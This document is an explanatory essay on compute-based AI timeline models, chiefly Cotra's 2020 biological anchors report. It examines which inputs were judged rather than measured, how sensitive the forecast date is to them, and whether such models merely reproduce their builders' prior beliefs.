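# How far AI timeline models are tuned to their builders' prior intuitions

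## What a compute-based timeline model is and what its critics charge

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when very capable AI will arrive. Its builder estimates how much computation it would take to create such an AI, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, adjusts for improving methods, and finds the year in which developers can first afford enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec made forecasts of this kind in the 1970s. The best-known modern example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, and several groups have built successors since.

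Measurements don't settle most of the inputs, so the builder has to choose them. Critics charge that these choices together reproduce the date the builder had in mind at the start. A reader of a 2032 forecast would want to know whether that date is a result of the calculation or an assumption behind it.

### The arithmetic

Modelers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that modelers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about three years to train GPT-3. Early forecasters asked when a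 computer would run as fast as a brain, whereas Cotra and her successors ask when somebody can pay for the total computation needed for training.

The requirement usually starts from an anchor, a known quantity such as the computation a human brain performs. From it the modeler derives the FLOP that training advanced AI would take with today's methods. Affordable computation then grows as companies spend more, as chips get cheaper per FLOP and as developers let training runs go on for longer. Meanwhile algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Modelers multiply training computation by the gain from algorithmic progress and call the product effective compute. If R is the requirement, C is today's largest training run, and effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, then

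wait in years = log(R / C) ÷ log(G).

Astral Codex Ten cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress contributes another 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year after rounding. At that rate, training runs would reach a requirement a million times larger than today's largest run in just under six years. A tenfold error in the requirement, R, moves the date by only about a year. An error in the growth rate, G, affects the whole wait. If effective compute grew 3.3-fold a year, closing the same gap would take eleven and a half years.

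Some recent modelers keep this structure but no longer rely on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to set the effective compute required for what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the human coders at a leading AI company. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled people.

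Since the inputs are uncertain, modelers often enter ranges and run the calculation many times, which produces a spread of dates. The median is the date by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving, according to the forecast. The mode is the single most likely year. AI could arrive decades later than expected but cannot arrive in the past, so the spread tends to have a long late tail, which puts the median after the mode.

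People confuse a forecast's median with its mode, which can make a change in the forecast look larger than it is. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group had tried to write down what it thought most likely, though for timelines "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". After the scenario came out, newspapers reported that the group had pushed its date back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to substantial errors in those reports. It lists the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among the papers that compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerates any delay.

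### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec put the gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million and concluded that engineers could close it in ten years. He later revised the date several times, as he recounted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) and *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

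| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | 10 years |
| Around 1980 | 10¹² | A multimillion-dollar supercomputer | 20 years |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 personal computer | 40 years |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | 40 years |

Later writers often credit Moravec with a forecast of 2010 for humanlike AI. His 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before that year. The hardware came early, but humanlike AI did not come with it. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh machines for about $6 million.

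The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same calculation with a higher estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. He granted that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and looked to reverse engineering of the brain for the software. He also bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, by conversing as convincingly as a person, by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of the bet.

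Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, got the idea from one of Kurzweil's books. In Patel's 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said he read it in about 2001 and worked out that developers in the 2020s would be able to train on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, with a mean estimate of 2028 and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. But he also wrote in the 2009 post that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. His date therefore depended heavily on a judgment about research that trends in computer speed could not supply.

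### Where the modeler has to choose

A free choice is an input, weight, equation or adjustment that the modeler must pick because the evidence does not settle it. The early forecasts contain most kinds of free choice.

Anchors are the most obvious place for a builder's prior intuitions to enter the model. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. Ten years earlier, Moravec had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10¹³. He had a reason to switch, since brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, but nobody had measured which scaling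 was right. Kurzweil counted connections instead and got a figure 200 times higher than 10¹⁴.

A modeler who uses several anchors, as Cotra did, must also decide how much weight to give each one. Priors are a related choice. They are the probabilities the modeler assigns before looking at the data, such as a 10% chance that no affordable amount of computation will be enough.

Growth rates are more a matter of fact, but a forecast still depends on which period's rate it uses. Moravec's 1998 paper reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. A thousandfold gap takes twenty years to close at the oldest of those rates and ten at the newest. Spending is harder to project, because it depends on what people will want. Moravec thought that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to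 imitate one human being, so he based his forecast on when a $1,000 machine could do it. Going from a $10 million computer to a $1,000 one takes about thirteen doublings, or twenty years at 18 months each. His changing view of who would pay moved his dates more than the hundredfold rise in his estimate of the computing power required. The view he ended with was wrong, since companies now build giant data centers for AI.

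The choice of equation matters too. Kurzweil believed that growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Legg had doubted this, but in 2009 he came to see some evidence for it, though he still did not expect it to last much longer.

A timeline model's forecast also depends on the milestone it is meant to date. Kurzweil's 2005 book put the "singularity", a profound transformation of human capability, at about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In that calculation, the computing power that industry produces each year matches all living human brains in the early 2030s and is a billion times greater by the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil places the singularity. Requiring a billion times the power of all human brains, instead of a match, moves the forecast back by more than a decade, and AI Impacts could not see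 why a billion should be the threshold.

Finally, the modeler can use judgment to adjust the date after running the model. At the end of 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes and data shortages that the model left out. The adjusted date that a modeler endorses is called an all-things-considered forecast.

### Three claims in one charge

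Critics who call a model tuned may be making any of three claims. The flexibility claim is that the model could have produced almost any date. The tuning claim is that the builder, knowingly or not, made the free choices so that the output matched a date they already found plausible. The no-evidence claim is that the date gives readers no reason to change their minds. People argue from the first claim to the second and then to the third as if each followed from the one before.

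A timeline model can be very flexible without anyone having tuned it. Suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, and a modeler considers any requirement for advanced AI from 10²⁸ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP defensible, along with any growth in effective compute from threefold to tenfold a year. Depending on the inputs she chooses, advanced AI is between two and about twenty-nine years away. But she has no preferred date. She asks outside specialists for both inputs without telling them what the answers are for, and they reply 10³⁴ FLOP and 5.5-fold. She runs the arithmetic once and publishes the result, about eleven years.

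Whether the eleven-year result should change a reader's estimate depends on what the specialists know. Suppose their answers would imply a wait of under fifteen years 60% of the time if AI is that close, and 30% of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, is then two. A reader who started at even odds that AI is under fifteen years away should end at two to one. If the specialists were guessing at random, the two percentages would be equal and the result would not be evidence either way, even though the range of possible dates would be just as wide. Critics who say the result is no evidence therefore need to argue that the inputs are poor, as well as that the model is flexible.

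Even if a builder were shown to have fitted a model's date to an earlier belief, the date would still reveal that belief, which may be useful if the builder is well informed. But it would be a mistake to count the belief and the model as two separate pieces of evidence.

Testing a model for flexibility requires no knowledge of its builder, only varying the choices within the range that informed people defend and seeing how far the date moves. A spread of decades supports the claim that the model is flexible, while a spread of a few years counts against it. Kurzweil defended his forecast on similar grounds, arguing that errors of whole orders of magnitude in the brain estimate shift the date only a little, with a factor of 100 worth roughly six years. That is a fair defense of the anchor, but it doesn't address the growth rate, the buyer's budget or the milestone. Some critics of Cotra's report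 attacked the anchors themselves, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 2021. The blogger nostalgebraist instead complained, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, that the whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If so, one or two inputs largely determine the date, and much of the model's apparent flexibility has little effect on it.

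Showing that a builder tuned a model takes evidence about how the model was made. Drafts in which the builder changed inputs after seeing the date would support the charge, as would a series of close judgment calls that all moved the date in the same direction. Inputs fixed before the first run would count against it, as would builders who gave up a date they already believed for the model's. A match between the output and an earlier belief is weak evidence, because the same facts may have shaped both. Legg had predicted 2025 for ten years when he tried in 2009 to quantify his beliefs more systematically, and the most likely year came out at about 2025. He may have fitted the calculation to the date, or the trends behind his forecast may have held up and given him no reason to change it. Guesses about motive are weaker still, because critics use them to explain both late and early dates.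 Astral Codex Ten reports that some critics say forecasters choose a date too distant for anyone to check, while others say they choose one early enough that they personally will live forever.

The claim that a model provides no evidence gains support if the model would have predicted the same date whatever the measurements were, or if it forecasts no better than a much simpler rule. The claim loses support if replacing the builder's guesses with later measurements brings the predicted date closer to the actual one. It may also hold for only some parts of a model. Moravec's price trend was good evidence about when a few million dollars would buy 10¹³ operations per second, but turned out to be poor evidence about when a machine would think like a person.

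## Listing the free choices in the 2020 biological anchors report

In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) addresses the narrower question of when somebody will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, and a transformative model is a single AI that, once many copies of it are running, changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated a 10% chance that training one would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a nearly 80% chance by 2100.

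Cotra circulated the report as a draft and warned in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that "many input parameters aren't pinned down well". An auditor of a report like this can list the inputs in the order the calculation uses them and note the source of each. The report itself is a safer source than summaries, which contain slips. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* swaps the weights on two of the anchors, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the value of a third anchor from before Cotra raised it by four orders of magnitude.

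### From the brain to a training run

The calculation starts with how fast the brain computes. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had just estimated this at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. According to *Biological Anchors*, he reasoned that the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one FLOP. Cotra used 10¹⁵ as her central figure. Moravec's last estimate and Kurzweil's both fall within Carlsmith's range.

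Cotra then assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. She based the factor of ten on comparisons between technology and its natural counterparts. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as the living things they resemble. Cotra also compared existing AIs with animals of similar computing power, for instance a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee. *Biological Anchors* raises the reasonable question of which tasks the two should be equally good at.

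The next choice is the model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Existing networks perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra thought that processing 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would match human speech and reaction speeds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain.

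A bigger model needs more training data. Cotra's formula for the computation is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, and H is how many subjective seconds each example lasts. In one worked example she set K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, figures she drew from the way existing networks' data needs grow with size. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹ parameters, so applying the formula to a transformative model means extending the pattern to a network about three thousand times larger.

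That worked example was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra gave it 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and examples lasting an hour. The formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (Anyone checking the sum should know that the printed equation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs. That would make the answer about 17 times larger, but the printed total is the right one for 3 × 10⁹.)

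Cotra called H, the horizon, her biggest source of uncertainty. H is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes a second for playing a slot machine but may take ten years for founding a company. She considered every value from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly AIs learned. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas human professionals need a few years. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand. Training would instead have to select models for their ability to learn, as evolution selected animals, and evolution's feedback came once a generation. The case for shorter horizons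 is that people can judge individual steps without waiting for the final outcome, and that long decisions may break down into short pieces of reasoning. Several researchers also told her that most of the training computation might go to learning to predict what comes next, a task with a very short horizon.

The data available in 2020 could not settle the horizon length. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fraction q of the training examples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills ten times longer, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and nobody had measured q. Cotra divided the possible horizons "somewhat arbitrarily" into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude, with midpoints of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year. She treated each band as a separate anchor.

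### The six anchors

Three of the six anchors are the horizon bands. The other three are based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. The table gives each anchor's median requirement with 2020 methods, the weight Cotra put on the anchor, and how far and how fast she expected algorithmic progress to lower the requirement.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP, 2020 | Weight | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall by 2100 |
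|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain speed, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Brain speed, examples of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
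| Long horizon | Brain speed, examples of 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | Requirement above the evolution anchor | n/a | 10% | n/a | n/a |

The lifetime anchor began by multiplying a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. Cotra thought this was far too low, because GPT-3 had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and because Christiano's comparisons suggested that human technology lags behind nature even more in how efficiently things are made than in how efficiently they run. She raised the median a thousandfold, again "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10²⁷.

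She then made a correction that affected all the anchors. If a training run as large as AlphaStar's could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one by 2020, or at least made a great deal of money trying. So she ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, applied a shrinking penalty between 10²³ and 10²⁷, and left higher requirements unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, moving its median to 10²⁸, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution. It barely changed the others. She was right to use the observation that transformative AI didn't yet exist, but she chose the two cutoffs herself.

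The genome anchor is based on an unusually solid number. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Cotra had little doubt about that figure. The analogy may still be poor. *Biological Anchors* points out that the Japanese canopy plant's genome is fifty times larger than ours. Cotra was also "quite skeptical" that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters for its computing power. She kept the anchor because the genome might hint at how much of a model's training needs a long horizon.

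The evolution anchor took the most guesswork. Cotra estimated that animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, that about 10²¹ were alive at any moment, and that the average one was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. Multiplying these gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She believed that engineers could use less computation than this, for example through smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She also knowingly left some things out, such as the computation needed to simulate DNA in the earliest animals. She used what she called "an easy fudge" and let the two errors offset each other.

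Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, pointed out a larger omission. Rerunning evolution would require simulating the world animals evolved in as well as their brains. Sempere thought the error could be many orders of magnitude, which would make the anchor less useful as an upper bound. When discussing how to train agents on long tasks, Cotra expected that running the environment would take much less compute than running the agent. That is plausible for a model the size of a human brain, but much less plausible for one the size of a worm's.

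Cotra had another reason for leaving the evolution anchor where it was. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed strange to her because the evolution hypothesis is supposed to be the more pessimistic of the two. She therefore set at least one input partly by looking at the result it would produce. She was checking the order of the anchors, though, which is different from checking the forecast date.

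### Weights and the rule for combining them

Cotra assigned the weights from the top down. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's or less would be, so the evolution anchor got the 10% difference. She then gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to short horizons, 10% to the genome anchor and 30% to medium horizons, which left 15% for long horizons. Medium horizons got the most because she expected researchers to find ways to make a task that naturally takes months two or three orders of magnitude shorter, but not five or six.

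No data went directly into these percentages. Cotra wrote that they were "dependent on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". She could defend raising the 10% for "none of these" to 25%, though not to 50%. She could also see someone replacing her 80% with a number closer to one third. At one third, even the long-horizon anchor's estimate of the required computation would be twice as likely as not to be too low. Someone could therefore accept every biological estimate in the report and still disagree with Cotra by several orders of magnitude about how much computation is required.

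Cotra also chose how to combine the anchors, adding their distributions together in proportion to their weights. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism was of the report's "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). One alternative is to treat the anchors as independent measurements of the same quantity. For example, two anchors might be centered on 10³¹ and 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Adding them in equal parts gives a standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude, while treating them as independent measurements gives 2.1. The center is the same, but adding them makes very early and very late dates more likely. Cotra's rule seems better here because the anchors are rival accounts of what training requires, and five of the six use the same estimate of the brain's speed.

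### Algorithmic progress

Everything so far concerns the computation needed with 2020 methods. Cotra also had to estimate how quickly better methods would reduce it. Of the model's four main components (the others were the 2020 requirement, computing prices and spending), she had spent the least time on this one. Her section on it, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, opens with "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

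Her main evidence was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Hernandez and Brown studied programs that classify photographs. They trained six models from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on a standard set of images. The best 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across the six, the computation required halved about every 16 months. They also described a similar trend in commercial software for solving optimization problems, where the time needed on the same hardware halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

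Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She did not examine it in detail because most of it predated modern AI methods and measured progress in other terms. Christiano, who knew the results, told her they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

She then lengthened the halving time for two reasons. Large groups of researchers had been competing to improve image classification, but nobody could directly improve the efficiency of a transformative model that did not exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before the total computation needed to train it fell by half. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust and that some readers would rather shorten the halving time. One argument for shortening it is that a test that holds performance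 at the 2012 level does not measure the benefit of methods that make new abilities possible.

The halving times she chose run from 24 to 42 months. The longest, for the lifetime anchor, is slower than any in the evidence she cited. Over twenty years, a 16-month halving time reduces the requirement about 33,000-fold, a 24-month one about 1,000-fold and a 36-month one about 100-fold. Her adjustment therefore raised the 2040 requirement by 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. She had plausible reasons for it but no measurements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that put the halving time for language models at six to eight months.

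The ceilings on algorithmic progress get less attention than the halving times, but they may matter as much. Cotra allowed the short-horizon compute requirement to fall at most 100-fold by 2100, though the compute needed for image classification had already fallen 44-fold in seven years. At a steady pace, each anchor would reach its ceiling in 20 to 33 years, so algorithmic progress would have nearly stopped under every anchor by the early 2050s, around the report's median date.

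The report also assigned slower algorithmic progress, and lower limits on it, to the anchors that require less training compute. This is somewhat reasonable, because if training already takes little compute, researchers have less waste to remove. But it also brings the anchors closer together, shrinking the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians from thirteen orders of magnitude in 2020 to ten in 2100.

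### Prices, spending and the published dates

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. *Biological Anchors* notes that she acknowledged it had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she had heard good things about upcoming chips and expected the faster long-run trend to return. She thought her hardware forecasts were the estimates most likely to be knowably wrong, because she had not read the semiconductor industry's technical reports or interviewed hardware experts.

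For spending, Cotra extended the recent rise in training costs to reach $1 billion for the largest run in 2025, compared with a little over $1 million for AlphaStar. After 2025, she assumed spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. She based this limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.5% of American output at its height, half the share her limit allows.

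All these pieces fit into one expression. The probability that a transformative model is affordable by year t is

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ( S(t) × D(t) × Aᵢ(t) ).

S(t) is the most that anyone will spend on a training run in year t, D(t) is how many FLOP a dollar buys, and Aᵢ(t) is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020 under anchor i. Their product is the effective compute. Fᵢ is the probability, if anchor i is right, that this much compute would have been enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and wᵢ is the anchor's weight. The weights add up to 90%. Cotra gave the other 10% to the possibility that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor, and assumed that no transformative model would arrive this century in that case, so P(t) cannot rise above 90% before 2100.

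A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts combine. By 2045, the price of compute would have halved ten times, so a dollar would buy about 10²⁰ FLOP. One percent of American output would be about $400 billion, enough for 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Algorithmic progress would have reached its ceiling, cutting the anchor's median from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The median requirement therefore becomes affordable in about 2045. The published median is later because the full calculation includes the long-horizon and evolution anchors and the 10% chance that none of the anchors is high enough.

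Epoch AI reports the full result as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra also chose to use the year in which somebody could afford to train a transformative model as her central estimate of when one is likely to arrive, a decision that no term in the formula represents. In a passage that Holden Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she reasoned that her probabilities ought to be too low, because training one enormous model is only one of several routes to transformative AI. But she thought that other distortions pushed them up, and she found it "fairly unclear" which way the total error went. According to Epoch AI, she expected the model to overstate the chances in the near term, when regulation or other bottlenecks could intervene, and to understate them later, when researchers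 would have had time to find other routes.

### Sorting the choices by their evidence

In the last column, "measured" means that somebody had collected data on the quantity itself, "analogy" means that Cotra used a number from something she considered similar, and "judged" means that she weighed arguments and picked a value. Many entries combine these.

| Choice | Value | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
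| Brain computation | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Synapse counts and firing rates, giving 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Analogy built on measurements |
| AI's efficiency relative to the brain | 10 times worse | Machines compared with natural counterparts | Analogy, then judged |
| Model size | 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters | Ratios in existing networks, giving 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Measured ratio, judged midpoint |
| Growth of data needs with size | Exponent of about 0.8 | Much smaller networks | Measured, then extrapolated |
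| Horizon | 1 second to 32 years | Lengths of tasks and of animal generations | Judged |
| Increase in the lifetime anchor | 1,000-fold | Data used by existing AIs, costs of manufacturing | Judged |
| Parameters in the genome anchor | 7.5 × 10⁸ | Size of the human genome | Measured, but a doubtful analogy |
| Computation done by evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | Worm populations, age of the first neurons | Analogy |
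| Penalty on cheap requirements | Full below 10²³ FLOP, none above 10²⁷ | Nobody had trained a transformative model | Observed fact, judged cutoffs |
| Anchor weights | 5% to 30% | Arguments about each anchor | Judged |
| Chance that every anchor is too low | 10% | AI's progress compared with evolution's | Judged |
| Combining rule | Weighted sum | Anchors are rival hypotheses | Judged |
| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | Six image classifiers (16 months), other software (13 to 36 months) | Measured, then judged upward |
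| Algorithmic ceiling | 100-fold to 100,000-fold | Expectations about each anchor | Judged |
| Hardware price | Halves every 2.5 years, up to a millionfold | Long-run trend, with recent halving in 3 to 4 years | Measured, then judged downward |
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years to 1% of output | Past training costs, wartime megaprojects | Extrapolation and analogy |
| Arrival date | Same as affordability date | Errors in both directions | Judged |

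The data narrowed the rates most. On the widest reading of the evidence, algorithmic halving times range from 13 to 36 months, less than a factor of three, and the hardware figures differ by less than a factor of two. The brain's speed and the model's size each had a range of four orders of magnitude, but those ranges were at least based on observations. The horizon could still vary by nine orders of magnitude, and the choice of anchor by thirteen.

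How far these open choices move the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing at the time. While spending, prices and algorithms are changing at Cotra's two-year and 2.5-year rates, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, and a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. In the early 2040s, spending reaches its limit and algorithmic progress starts to reach its ceilings. Once both have happened, effective compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year, and the same error moves the date by more than seven years. The report's median date falls in or near that slow period, so it is especially sensitive to the compute requirement, the report's least certain input.

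The judgment calls pushed the date in both directions. Cotra made it later by assuming that AI would be less efficient than the brain, raising the lifetime anchor, assuming slower algorithmic progress, and reserving 10% probability for a compute requirement out of reach this century. She made it earlier by expecting hardware prices to fall faster than they recently had and by projecting a thousandfold rise in spending within a few years. She also favored medium horizons over long ones, although she called the long-horizon anchor the "naive default" and had leaned toward long horizons when she began the work. This is mild evidence against the charge that she steered every close call toward a late date. The evidence is only mild because, with this many inputs left to judgment, a modeler who wanted a particular date could reach it by adjusting one or two.

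## Changing the inputs to see how far the date moves

A sensitivity analysis is a way to find which inputs move a model's forecast date the most. The analyst changes one or more inputs, reruns the model and records the new date. The simplest version changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their central values. A joint analysis changes several together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations.

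### A worked example

A simple timeline model might have just two inputs, the compute needed for advanced AI and the yearly growth in effective compute. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. If advanced AI would need 10³⁵ FLOP with that year's methods, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, closing the gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(4), or about 20 years, and the date is 2040. At tenfold a year, it takes 12 years, and the date is 2032. These growth rates are illustrative, and the example holds them constant, though real growth speeds up and slows down.

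| Growth in effective compute | Requirement 10³² FLOP | Requirement 10³⁵ FLOP | Requirement 10³⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 2043 | 2050 | 2058 |
| 4-fold a year | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
| 10-fold a year | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |

At fourfold annual growth, raising or lowering the requirement by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by about five years. Changing only the growth rate moves the date anywhere from 2032 to 2050.

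Growth has this effect because it compounds. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the requirement moves the date by less than four months. The same error in yearly growth, where effective compute really grows sixfold instead of fourfold, compounds to about 3,300-fold after twenty years and moves the date from 2040 to 2035.

The requirement may still be important, because nobody knows it to within a factor of 1.5. The medians of Cotra's anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude. A fair test varies each input over the range consistent with the evidence, which may be a factor of two for one input and a factor of a billion for another.

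Testing inputs one at a time can also misstate their combined effect. In the table, the higher requirement alone delays the date by five years and slower growth alone delays it by ten, but together they delay it by nearly eighteen, because the added requirement takes longer to meet when growth is slower. The lower requirement and faster growth bring the date forward by five and eight years separately, but by only eleven together.

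### Hobbhahn's rerun of the biological anchors model

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, put his own inputs into Cotra's model and described the results in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His best-guess inputs moved the median from about 2052 to about 2036.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times as much | About a third as much |
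| Algorithmic halving time | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Hardware price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% |
| Weight on short, medium and long horizons | 20%, 30%, 15% | 24%, 35%, 17% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| 10% chance by | About 2032 | About 2025 |
| 50% chance by | About 2052 | About 2036 |
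| 75% chance by | About 2085 | About 2052 |

He argued for a lower brain comparison on the grounds that people learn under limits that AI escapes. A person sees little data, can't split the learning across many copies and has a tight energy budget, so a human brain may have to be bigger than its abilities would otherwise require. Lowering the comparison reduces the training requirement more than proportionally, because in Cotra's formula a model that takes less computation to run also has fewer parameters and so needs fewer training examples. If the ratio of parameters to running computation stays fixed, running the model on about thirty times less computation cuts the training requirement for the horizon anchors about 500-fold. A rough calculation with Cotra's other inputs suggests that this change alone would make the medium-horizon requirement affordable in the mid-2030s instead of about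 2045.

Hobbhahn thought algorithms for language models were improving faster than those for the image classifiers Cotra had relied on. He also thought her estimate omitted gains from software that makes better use of chips, and the help AI was beginning to give researchers. He cut the evolution anchor because modern training searches far more efficiently than evolution did, and the genome anchor because he saw no plausible link between bytes of DNA and parameters in a network.

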